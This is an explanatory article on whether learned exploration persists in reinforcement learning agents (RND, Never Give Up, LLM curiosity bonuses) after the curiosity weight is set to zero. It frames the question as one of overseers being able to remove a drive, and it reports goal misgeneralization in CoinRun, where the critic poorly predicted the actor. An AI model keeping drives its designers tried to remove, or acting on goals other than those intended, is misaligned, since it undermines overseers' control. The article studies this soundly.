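# Setting the curiosity weight to zero at test time: what remains of learned exploration

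## Curiosity rewards, value estimates and what can be switched off

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a web browser, is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. Most of the agents relevant here play Atari console games, where the reward is points and one playthrough is an episode.

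Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The designer chooses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ before it is added to the total, called the return. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

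To choose well, an agent needs some estimate of what each action leads to. The action value $Q(x,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following some policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, distinguishes the value of an action when the agent then follows its given policy from the value when it follows the best possible one. The same action can look good under one assumption and poor under the other. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value acts greedily. During training, designers often add some randomness, for instance by having the agent occasionally take a random action.

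In some agents there is nothing more to the policy than that greedy choice. Change the value estimates and the behavior can change on the next step. Other agents have a separate policy network, the actor, and use a value estimator, the critic, only to train it: the critic supplies a baseline for how much reward to expect, and the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it did better than that. Once training is over, the critic of such an actor-critic agent has no further part in choosing actions. An engineer could delete it and the agent would play on exactly as before. ("Critic" also serves more loosely for the value-estimating part of an agent that has no actor. A value head is an output of the critic that estimates future reward from one source.)

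### Why agents get a curiosity bonus

All of this assumes that the agent happens to find some reward to learn from. In games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent may take hundreds of actions before it scores its first points (*Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020). Researchers call such rewards sparse. Pressing buttons at random is an impractical way to find them, because the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of possible states (*Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020).

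The usual remedy is to pay the agent for novelty. The task's own reward, such as game points, is the extrinsic reward. Alongside it the agent computes an intrinsic reward for itself, also known as the curiosity bonus, which is high in unfamiliar states and low in familiar ones. A simple version pays $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Training then runs on the sum

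$$r = r_e + \beta r_i$$

where $r_e$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_i$ the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ the curiosity weight. With $\beta = 0.3$, stepping into a brand-new room that holds no points counts as 0.3 of a point.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the size of $\beta$. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking practice in reinforcement learning, tests weights from 0 to 5 in a simple four-room environment. Larger weights spread the agent's behavior over a wider mix of states and actions, strongly at first and then less as the bonus decayed. At $\beta = 5$, the agent almost ignored the task reward until the bonus had decayed considerably.

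Curiosity bonuses are best known from Atari agents of 2018 to 2023, but they are still used, now for language model agents. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that halving the bonus, doubling it or replacing it with a different kind of novelty reward led to about the same final performance on a paint-mixing task in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. When the agent was trained without a bonus, its performance plateaued at a lower level.

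### Why designers want it gone

Deep reinforcement learning agents with a curiosity bonus typically train on the sum of that bonus and the extrinsic reward, but researchers measure performance on the extrinsic reward alone. A policy that is best for the sum need not be best for the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy map. The task rewards lie at the top, but a corridor along the bottom is full of squares the agent has never visited, so an agent early in training can raise its total reward by heading down the corridor. In the paper's Atari experiments, a curiosity bonus helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in *James Bond* an agent trained without one did substantially better.

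A curiosity bonus can also cause problems that more training does not fix. The standard example is the "noisy TV". A source of random change, such as a screen of static, is always new, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by watching it and neglect the task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which they call "dancing with skulls", where curious agents behave riskily around the game's hazards.

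One answer is to design bonuses that disappear by themselves. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings work, because a persistent one may bias the trained policy away from the best solution. But a bonus that fades also stops driving exploration, so Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave Never Give Up, a DeepMind agent, a bonus that does not vanish. They acknowledge the drawback that the value estimates then encode the exploratory behavior directly, and "it cannot be easily turned off".

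Setting $\beta$ to zero for the test may not stop an agent trained with $\beta$ above zero from exploring. The parameter only scales a reward, and rewards affect the agent's behavior through training. An agent whose network weights no longer change learns nothing from the rewards it receives at test time, and any effect curiosity had on it is already in its networks. Persistence means that curiosity-shaped behavior continues after $\beta$ is set to zero. Published test scores are weak evidence for or against persistence, because an agent can score well and still wander, or score badly for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

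The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Curiosity is a small and unusually clear example of a drive that designers add as a means to something else and want to remove once it has served its purpose. An agent might keep such a drive anyway. But if its critic kept separate estimates of expected value for the task and for curiosity, an overseer could in principle remove the curiosity estimate and change the agent's behavior immediately, whereas retraining would take time to remove the drive. That kind of control would be valuable over a more capable system, so it is worth testing on an agent that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*.

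### What "switching off" can mean

At least three different operations go by this name, and they need not give the same result.

One way to switch off curiosity is to select the zero-weight policy. Never Give Up learns a family of policies with different curiosity weights, using a single network that takes the weight $\beta$ as an input. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues propose turning exploration off by acting greedily on $Q(x,a,0)$, the action values for the policy with $\beta = 0$. This leaves the curious policies unchanged; the agent runs a different policy, which was trained to maximize only extrinsic reward. Any curiosity in its behavior would have to come from what it shares with the other policies, chiefly the network's weights.

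Dropping the curiosity term is a more invasive operation. It requires a critic that estimates the two kinds of reward separately, as Agent57 does with separate networks, so that

$$Q(x,a) = Q_e(x,a) + \beta Q_i(x,a).$$

The designer takes a policy trained with $\beta$ above zero and leaves the second term out when choosing actions, so the agent picks whichever action has the highest $Q_e$. An action value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. In Agent57, $Q_e$ estimates the points to come if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts on the full sum, curiosity included. Deleting the term changes which action the agent picks now, but $Q_e$ is still based on that later behavior.

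In an actor-critic agent, the same deletion has no effect at test time because the actor runs without the critic. Separate critics can still affect what an actor learns during training. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) gives each of several exploratory policies an intrinsic and an extrinsic critic, then uses the extrinsic critics to train another policy for the task.

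Removing the novelty signal from the agent's inputs is the easiest operation to overlook. At every step, Never Give Up's network receives the previous step's action, extrinsic reward and intrinsic reward. The evaluation program also computes the intrinsic reward, so an agent running with $\beta = 0$ still receives a measure of how novel its last state was, unaffected by the curiosity weight. The network could have learned to use this measure as a cue, continuing when it is high and turning back when it is low. An engineer can remove this cue by feeding in a constant instead, but the network never trained with a constant in that input, so a change in its behavior might reflect either the loss of the cue or the unfamiliar input.

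None of these operations changes the agent's weights, whereas further training without the bonus does. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, one of the methods that Forbes and colleagues tested, phases the bonus out during training. It multiplies the expected return from the bonus by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ each episode. With $C = 1{,}000$, the coefficient reaches zero after about 1,000 episodes, ideally with enough training left for the agent to unlearn any detours the bonus taught it. Forbes and colleagues compared this method with two others, and all three guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of them outperformed an agent that kept its bonus. Even where fading works, an agent that stops exploring after a long period of training on points alone may have done so because new learning overwrote its old habits. This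 is not evidence that setting the curiosity weight to zero in the finished agent would have stopped them.

### Persisting skill and persisting drive

Exploration also teaches the agent skills. After millions of steps spent seeking novelty, it may have learned to climb ladders, time its jumps and cross a dozen rooms alive before scoring a point. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues rely on this, since they expect skills learned without any extrinsic reward to transfer quickly to the zero-weight policy. Designers want the agent to keep these skills when the curiosity weight is set to zero, but to stop exploring for its own sake. An agent that still did so might enter a side room because it is new, even though it already knows where the points are.

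A leftover drive to explore and learned skills used to seek reward can look identical in a recording of play. An agent crossing ten empty rooms may be heading for treasure in the eleventh, or it may be exploring for its own sake. If it has taken a short route to the treasure many times and still makes detours that lose it points, a leftover drive becomes the more likely explanation. Behavior in unfamiliar levels is harder to interpret, because searching may be the best way to score there, and an agent trained only on points might search as well. Comparing against a never-curious baseline, a comparable agent trained without any intrinsic reward, helps show whether the searching comes from curiosity training. In games with the sparsest rewards, though, the baseline may never get past the first few rooms. It would then lack the skills as well as the drive, so the comparison would not separate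 them.

The habit that training leaves behind may also be one of collecting the intrinsic bonus, which is different from seeking information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares policies by the histories of actions and observations they collect. Roughly, one policy explores strictly better than another if its history can stand in for the other's in every possible world, but not vice versa. By that standard, maximizing an intrinsic reward need not yield the most informative experience. An agent that still dances with skulls at $\beta = 0$ would therefore count as showing persistence even if it never entered a new room.

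## Random network distillation: two value heads and one policy

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave an Atari agent two value heads, one for points and one for curiosity. Setting the curiosity head to zero after training doesn't change the agent's behavior, because it is an actor-critic agent and its policy chooses actions without using the value heads.

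### The novelty signal

The agent measures novelty with two extra neural networks that play no part in choosing moves. One, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each game screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on screens the agent has seen. The intrinsic reward for reaching a state $s$ is the predictor's squared error:

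$$r_i = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the predictor. The error is small on familiar screens, where the predictor has had practice, and larger on new ones. Burda and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on fresh images of that digit fell as they put more of them in the mixture.

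When the task is to copy a random network, there is always a right answer to learn, because the target's output depends only on the current screen. Predicting what will happen next in the game, the more obvious choice, leads to the noisy TV problem, since some events are unpredictable however often the agent sees them. When Burda and colleagues swapped in a bonus for failing to predict the next screen's features, the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so near a doorway the agent could never tell which room it would be in next, and it kept earning the bonus. That agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 with random network distillation and 2,497 with no bonus.

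### Why there are two heads

Burda and colleagues wanted the return for points to be episodic, so that it stops at "game over", and the return for novelty to be non-episodic, so that it continues into the next game. If the novelty return also stopped, the agent might become too cautious to try a risky jump toward an unexplored room. If the return for points continued into the next game, the agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

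The two rewards also have different discount factors. By default, $\gamma_E = 0.999$ for points, which gives a horizon of roughly 1,000 steps, and $\gamma_I = 0.99$ for novelty, which gives roughly 100 steps. One value estimate cannot follow both sets of rules, but a return is a sum of rewards, so the critic can learn the two parts separately and add them: $V = V_E + V_I$.

### How curiosity enters the policy

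The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method. It plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each, then computes an advantage for every action, which is how much better things turned out than the critic expected. Each reward has its own advantage. Looking one step ahead, the two are

$$\delta_E = r_e + \gamma_E V_E(s') - V_E(s), \qquad \delta_I = r_i + \gamma_I V_I(s') - V_I(s)$$

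where $s'$ is the next state. PPO combines these differences over the steps that follow to get the full advantages, $A_E$ and $A_I$, and the agent adds them together. With the default weights of 2 for points and 1 for novelty,

$$A = 2A_E + A_I,$$

which amounts to a curiosity weight $\beta$ of 0.5.

Now let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the policy network and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. PPO adjusts $\theta$ to increase

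$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 0.9, 1.1)\,A\big)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

The clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability by more than about 10% in one round. At the start of a round $\rho$ is 1, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[(2A_E + A_I)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right].$$

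The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. It is multiplied by a number that includes the intrinsic advantage. The updated weights contain no record of which reward caused the change.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to enter a side room or walk past, and this time it enters. The detour wastes a little time, so $A_E = -0.1$, but the room is new, so $A_I = 0.5$. With a weight of 2 on $A_E$ and 1 on $A_I$, the total is $2(-0.1) + 0.5 = 0.3$. If the policy has only these two options, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the chance of entering from 50% to 57%. With the extrinsic term alone, the same step would lower it to 45%.

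At test time the agent samples its actions from $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which includes neither value head nor $\beta$. Given the same random numbers, it therefore makes the same moves at $\beta = 0$ as at $\beta = 0.5$. The agent learns only one policy, so there is no separate zero-weight policy to select. The policy's only inputs are game screens, with no novelty signal to remove. Even with a complete log of training, an engineer could not simply subtract the curious updates, because later updates depended on rooms that curiosity had led the agent into, in some of which it learned how to score.

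The curiosity weight $\beta$ does matter if training resumes. At $\beta = 0$, new updates would train the policy on points alone. Separate value heads should help a little here, because $V_E$ already predicts points, whereas a single combined head would still include novelty bonuses in its predictions until it was retrained.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives the actor $\beta$ and the current intrinsic reward as inputs, and randomizes $\beta$ during training. Setting $\beta$ to zero can therefore change the actor's next action.

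### What the second head was good for

Using separate value heads for the two rewards did not help by itself. Burda and colleagues compared one head with two on *Montezuma's Revenge*, making both returns episodic and setting both discount factors to 0.99. The single head did slightly better, although they had expected two heads to do better, partly because separate targets give the critic more to learn from.

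The second value head helped because it allowed the novelty return to be non-episodic and each reward to have its own discount factor. Agents explored more rooms when the novelty return was non-episodic, although their average score stayed about the same. Non-episodic returns also worked best for agents that trained on novelty alone. With $\gamma_I = 0.999$, one of those runs found 21 rooms, and four out of five reached a best score of 6,700 without training on points. For agents that trained on both rewards, raising $\gamma_E$ from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising $\gamma_I$ as well made it worse.

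An agent trained without the curiosity bonus is a more useful baseline in games where it scores about as well as the agent trained with it. In the paper's results, the agent with the bonus averaged 1,859 points on *Venture* and 8,666 on *Private Eye*, while plain PPO scored 0 and 105, so plain PPO is too weak to serve as the baseline in those two games. The scores were much closer on *Gravitar* (3,906 with the bonus and 3,426 without) and *Solaris* (3,282 and 3,387), so any difference in how much the two agents wander there would be easier to attribute to curiosity.

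### Dancing with skulls

The phrase "dancing with skulls" comes from this paper. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges, and they saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*. They tentatively attribute this to dangerous states being hard to reach, so that the agent has seen them less often than safe ones. The non-episodic return may also contribute, since "game over" cuts off future points but not future novelty rewards.

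The paper reports this informally, with no count of how often it happened and no comparison with the plain PPO agent. But if curiosity training did produce the dancing, its persistence follows from the design, because any saved copy of the agent that dances will dance just as much at $\beta = 0$.

It is less clear how long the habit would last under further training on points alone. The dancing started when the agent had no more points within easy reach. If the detour loses the agent no points, $A_E$ is close to zero and training does little to push the policy away from it. A habit that makes the agent lose lives before it can score should fade sooner.

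### When the actor and critic disagree

The value heads might indicate the policy's goal even if they can't control the policy, but an overseer has reason to be careful about taking a low $V_I$ in front of an unopened door as a sign that the agent will walk past. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

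The critic had not learned to value the coin either. It assigned much higher values to the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's visibility did not discernibly change its estimates. But the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had also favored that spot, it would have stayed there or come back, but in all 114 cases it ran through the wall and kept going right.

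This agent had a single task reward and no curiosity bonus, and it had never encountered a passable wall in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how far $V_I$ and a curious policy might diverge in familiar rooms. It does show that a critic can train an actor and still predict that actor's behavior poorly in new places, which is where an overseer would most want to predict curiosity.

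### The same design in 2026

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes random network distillation as widely used and uses it as a baseline. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, use it to train teams of agents in a battle simulator. They compute separate advantages for the task and for novelty, then add them, with a coefficient of 0.5 on the intrinsic reward.

In one scenario, a team within range of a stationary enemy keeps losing reward until it lands a hit. Teams with the bonus began winning at a meaningful rate after 15 million steps. In an easier version, where teams can approach from the enemy's blind spots, the bonus sped up early learning, but results varied a lot between runs. Teams without the bonus but with a stronger incentive to vary their actions reached similar win rates after about 20 million steps.

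The critic is even more removed from choosing actions here than in the Atari agent. During training it receives the state of the whole battlefield, but during play each unit observes only its immediate surroundings, so the units could not use the critic.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

With language models, researchers often use curiosity bonuses on math problems where the only task reward is for a correct final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that novelty is harder to define in text than in a game. The methods differ mainly in how they define it. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a random target and a predictor, much as in the Atari agent, but scores each answer as a whole and gives the bonus only to wrong answers. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a second copy of the language model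 to estimate how often similar text has come up before. *ExTra* (2026) compares sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of what a text means. For agents that act over several turns, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalizes returning to states the agent has already seen.

Many of these models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and bases each answer's advantage on how its reward compares with the group's average. Gao and colleagues then add the bonus:

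$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + r_i$$

From there, novelty reaches the policy's weights by the same route as in the Atari agent, but without its own value head. Gao and colleagues also tried PPO, which has a critic, but even there they add the bonus after the critic's estimates are computed, to avoid distorting them. With GRPO, the bonus raised accuracy on Countdown-4, a set of arithmetic puzzles, from 38.7% to 47.4%. Zhang and colleagues also add their bonus to the advantage, and they cap it so that it doesn't overwhelm the task reward. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition with only 30 problems, their bonus raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 50% to 60%, a difference of three problems.

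One version of the method in *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) has up to 16 value heads. Unlike the heads in the Atari design, they all estimate the task reward, each from a different sample of the training data. The curiosity bonus is the amount by which they disagree, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar material. Deleting one head would remove an estimate of the task reward and leave the curiosity bonus in place.

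Another version rewards answers to which the model assigned low probability, and Dai and colleagues tested several ways of reducing that bonus during training. With a constant weight, the model averaged 48.2% across four math benchmarks, the same as with no bonus. When they cut the weight abruptly partway through training, it averaged 50.6%. The randomness of the model's choices fluctuated throughout training with the constant bonus, but settled after the abrupt cut. This fits the idea that a policy needs further training to lose what it learned from a bonus, although they did not test whether the finished models still favored novelty.

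None of these methods leaves a curiosity value head in the deployed model, because the policy alone generates the text and the novelty networks and any critic are used only in training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) proposes a behavioral test for curious language agents. Among actions of similar task value, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the intrinsic signal is removed. A model that learned the preference from a training-time bonus would fail the second condition, because it would still have the preference after training, when the signal is gone.

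## Never Give Up: one network tested with and without curiosity on 57 games

Unlike the random network distillation agent, Never Give Up has a curiosity setting that an engineer can change after training. It takes the action with the highest estimated value instead of using an actor, and the network that estimates these values takes the curiosity weight as an input. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained the agent on 57 Atari games in 2020. An appendix to their paper gives its scores with the weight at zero and at 0.3, alongside those of a similar agent trained without a curiosity bonus. Setting the weight to zero recovers nearly all the points that the curious setting loses on *Pong*, but none of those it loses on *Surround*.

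### A bonus that starts over with every game

The agent measures novelty on two timescales, and the shorter one is a single game. A network $f$ compresses each screen into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train $f$ on a side task, predicting from two consecutive screens which action the agent took between them. Details that don't help with this, such as static on a television, tend to drop out of the embedding. The bonus therefore tends to reward finding new things the agent can control, which partly addresses the noisy TV problem.

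The agent stores the embeddings in a memory and empties it when the game ends. For each new screen $x$, it finds the ten most similar embeddings stored so far and computes

$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} K(f(x), f_i)} + c}, \qquad K(f(x), f_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(f(x), f_i)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, $d_m^2$ is a running average of squared distances to near neighbors, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are small constants. $K$ equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls toward zero as the distance between them grows. The sum is a soft count of earlier visits, so the bonus adapts the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule to screens that never repeat exactly. One close match gives a bonus of about 1, four give 0.5, and ten give 0.32, which is the minimum because only ten neighbors count. A screen with no close match gets a much larger bonus.

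The longer timescale is the whole of training. The agent runs random network distillation alongside the memory and turns the predictor's error into a factor $\alpha$, which is above 1 when the error is higher than its running average. The full intrinsic reward is

$$r_i = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

The agent can earn up to five times the episodic bonus for a screen unlike anything in earlier games. For a screen it has seen in thousands of games, the multiplier is 1, which leaves the episodic bonus unchanged.

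This bonus never vanishes because the memory is empty at the start of every game, so the agent again earns a bonus for visiting rooms it already knows well. Instead of phasing the bonus out, the designers rely on a policy that ignores it. The agent is a good test case because its curious policies still earn a substantial bonus at the end of training. If the bonus had faded long before then, we could learn little about the switch from a lack of curiosity at $\beta = 0$.

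### Thirty-two policies in one network

The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own curiosity weight $\beta_i$ and discount factor $\gamma_i$. The weights run from 0 to 0.3 along an S-shaped curve, so most lie near the ends, with twelve below 0.03 and thirteen above 0.27. The discount factor falls from 0.997 for the policy with $\beta = 0$ to 0.99 for the policy with $\beta = 0.3$. These values give horizons of roughly 333 and 100 steps, or about 22 and 7 seconds at 15 decisions per second of play. The curious policies can use a short horizon because the bonus arrives at every step, whereas points may come much later.

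One network, $Q(x, a, \beta_i)$, estimates action values for all 32 policies. At the start of each game, the program picks a policy uniformly at random and plays it until the game ends. It stores the experience in a shared buffer, which the network trains on. The network's input includes a list of 32 numbers, 31 zeros and a single 1, and the position of the 1 identifies the policy. To switch off curiosity, an engineer moves the 1 to the first place in the list.

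Never Give Up identifies exploration that "cannot be easily turned off" as a problem for an agent with a single value function trained on points plus bonus. It proposes a family of policies, which lets the agent act greedily on $Q(x, a, 0)$ instead.

In theory, setting the curiosity weight to zero prevents learned curiosity from lowering the score. If the network had learned $Q(x, a, 0)$ perfectly, the action with the highest value would be the best one for scoring points, given the discount factor, and curiosity could affect only the choice between equally good actions. Any remaining exploration that lowers the score must therefore come from errors in the estimates. Such errors are likely because the same weights also have to produce values for policies that are rewarded for exploring.

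Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use one network for all the policies so that the zero-weight policy can use skills the curious ones learn. Two policies, one curious and one not, would be enough in principle. They chose a larger family because those two can behave very differently, and they expected intermediate policies to make training smoother.

*Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (2025) adapts the method to teams of agents and keeps the nearest-neighbor bonus. For simplicity and to save computing resources, it leaves out the lifelong factor and the value network that takes $\beta$ as an input, so this version has no zero-weight policy to select.

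### Scores with the weight at zero and at 0.3

The never-curious baseline in the appendix is R2D2 (Retrace), the agent Never Give Up is built on, trained on points alone. Both agents use Retrace, a method for learning from experience that a different policy collected.

Comparing the three scores for a game gives a rough measure of how well the switch works. Take the points that the curious policy loses relative to the baseline, and ask what share of them comes back at $\beta = 0$:

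$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score at } \beta{=}0 \;-\; \text{score at } \beta{=}0.3}{\text{baseline score} \;-\; \text{score at } \beta{=}0.3}$$

A value of 100% means the zero-weight policy scores as well as an agent that was never curious, and 0% means it scores no better than the curious policy. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues do not report this share, so the last column below is calculated from their scores.

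| Game | Never-curious baseline | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 100 | 99.7 | 3.8 | nearly 100% |
| *Pong* | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 | 96% |
| *Breakout* | 839.7 | 559.2 | 387.6 | 38% |
| *Ice Hockey* | 85.1 | −4.1 | −0.5 | −4% |
| *Surround* | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 | −13% |
| *Robotank* | 142.4 | 9.1 | 24.9 | −13% |
| *Pitfall!* | −5.2 | 7,800 | 1,300 | no loss to recover |
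| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 | no loss to recover |

The contrast is largest in *Boxing*. With the 1 in the last place of the list, the network barely outscores its opponent. With the 1 in the first place, which sets the curiosity weight to zero, it wins by nearly the maximum margin, even though the same weights were also trained on years of simulated exploration.

*Pong* is similar. At $\beta = 0.3$ the agent loses by about ten points in a game to 21, far better than the 20.7-point loss from random play. It can hit the ball, but it may play less to win points because it also earns a bonus for new arrangements of ball and paddles. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for a two-player version, in which both sides trained on curiosity alone and their rallies grew longer until they broke the Atari emulator.

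Both games cap the score, though, so an agent could still explore without scoring lower. A *Pong* score can't go above 21, however quickly the agent wins, and *Boxing* stops at 100. An agent could circle the ring for a minute looking for unusual positions, then knock out its opponent and score the same as one that attacked immediately. The scores show that any curiosity left at $\beta = 0$ lowers the score very little, but not that the curiosity is gone. Rally length would be a better measure in *Pong*, since an agent that still prolonged rallies for their own sake would take longer to win.

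### Skills that outlast the bonus

In *Pitfall!*, a jungle game with hidden treasure and many ways to lose points, the agent trained on points alone scores −5.2, about what it would get by standing still. The curious policy scores 1,300 and the zero-weight policy 7,800. Never Give Up was the first algorithm to score above zero on this game without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

This result most strongly supports the idea that designers can keep the skills and drop the drive. The zero-weight policy must have gained something from curiosity, because an agent without curiosity made no progress. But it plays differently from the curious policy, scoring six times as much. If the drive had survived at full strength, a score closer to 1,300 would be more likely, though a weaker drive could easily have survived. The zero-weight policy also has the longer horizon, which helps when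 treasures are far apart, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with curiosity.

Never Give Up also beat the never-curious baseline on *Private Eye*, a detective game in which clues are spread over a large map. It averaged 100,314 points against the baseline's 34,601 when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran it again for their Agent57 paper. But it didn't beat the baseline on every game that is hard to explore. On *Venture*, in the same set of runs, Never Give Up scored 1,747 and the baseline 2,013.

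The scores for *Montezuma's Revenge* are harder to interpret. Both settings beat the baseline easily, so the agent kept its skills without curiosity, but its score fell from 16,800 with curiosity to 10,400 with the weight at zero. The game gives points for keys, jewels and doors in rooms that are difficult to reach, so an agent that explores less may well score lower. The drop could therefore be a sign that setting the weight to zero does reduce exploration. It could also be noise, because this game's scores vary enormously between runs.

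In *Q\*bert*, the agent behaves much the same with and without curiosity. The player has to land on every cube of a pyramid, which is nearly what the curiosity bonus rewards. When the bonus and the task favor the same moves, switching off curiosity has little measurable effect, so similar behavior at both settings is not evidence that learned exploration persists.

### What the scores leave open

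More broadly, a game score does not measure whether an agent is curious. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains some Atari agents on a curiosity reward alone and, for most games, uses the game score to measure how well they explore, because high scores generally require visiting many different places. This is reasonable for agents that never receive the points as a reward. The Never Give Up appendix uses the score to measure how well the agent performs the task once exploration is off. A high score in *Pitfall!* could reflect either good exploration or good task performance. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, *BYOL-Explore* also counts the rooms an agent visits, which measures exploration more directly. The habit test used on animals suggests further controls.

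Even for a count of new rooms, the policy with $\beta = 0.3$ might be a poor standard of comparison, because it isn't necessarily the best explorer available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a simple environment where policies that maximize several standard intrinsic rewards, including count-based and prediction-error rewards, are all worse at gathering information than some alternative. Never Give Up's bonus combines those two types. If its zero-weight policy gathered as much information as the policy with $\beta = 0.3$, it might only be because neither gathered much.

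The comparison also changes two things at once. The policy with $\beta = 0.3$ is both more curious and more short-sighted than the one with $\beta = 0$, so the gap between them includes any effect of the discount factor. A control in the Agent57 paper gives some idea of how large that effect can be. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained R2D2 without curiosity but with a discount factor of 0.9999 instead of 0.997. Its score improved from below −10,000 to −4,596 on *Skiing*, where the score arrives only at the end of a run, and stayed at or very near the maximum on *Pong* and *Surround*. This control lengthens the horizon, whereas the curious policy has a shorter one, so it doesn't establish what happens at the curious policy's discount factor of 0.99. It does suggest that the discount factor is less of a concern in *Pong* than in games with distant rewards. The never-curious baseline and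 the zero-weight policy both use 0.997, so a gap between those two has some other cause.

The baseline also gets more practice at scoring, since it spends all its games trying to score. Never Give Up picks among 32 policies with equal probability, so the policy with exactly zero weight on novelty plays about 3% of the games. The eleven policies with weights just above zero behave almost the same way, and the network can learn about one policy from games that another played. But well over half of the network's experience comes from policies that give novelty substantial weight, so a low score at $\beta = 0$ could partly reflect too little practice at scoring.

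The Agent57 paper averages the score over three training runs and reports the highest value that average reaches during training. According to the paper, the original Never Give Up work did the same. If that applies to the appendix too, the peaks for $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.3$ may be billions of frames apart. The two columns would then come from networks saved at different times, but the question is what happens when an engineer changes the setting in one finished network.

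Three runs are also very few. The later runs show which results are reliable. The ± figures show the spread, and the last two columns show how a random player and a human do on the same games.

| Game | Never Give Up, run again | Baseline, run again | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 19.9 ± 0.3 | 20.95 ± 0.01 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| *Breakout* | 626 ± 43 | 860 ± 2 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| *Ice Hockey* | −3.2 ± 0.5 | 86.6 ± 1.2 | −11.2 | 0.9 |
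| *Surround* | −9.3 ± 0.7 | 9.96 ± 0.01 | −10.0 | 6.5 |
| *Robotank* | 11.6 ± 0.7 | 143.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| *Pitfall!* | 15,334 ± 15,107 | −0.5 ± 0.5 | −229 | 6,464 |
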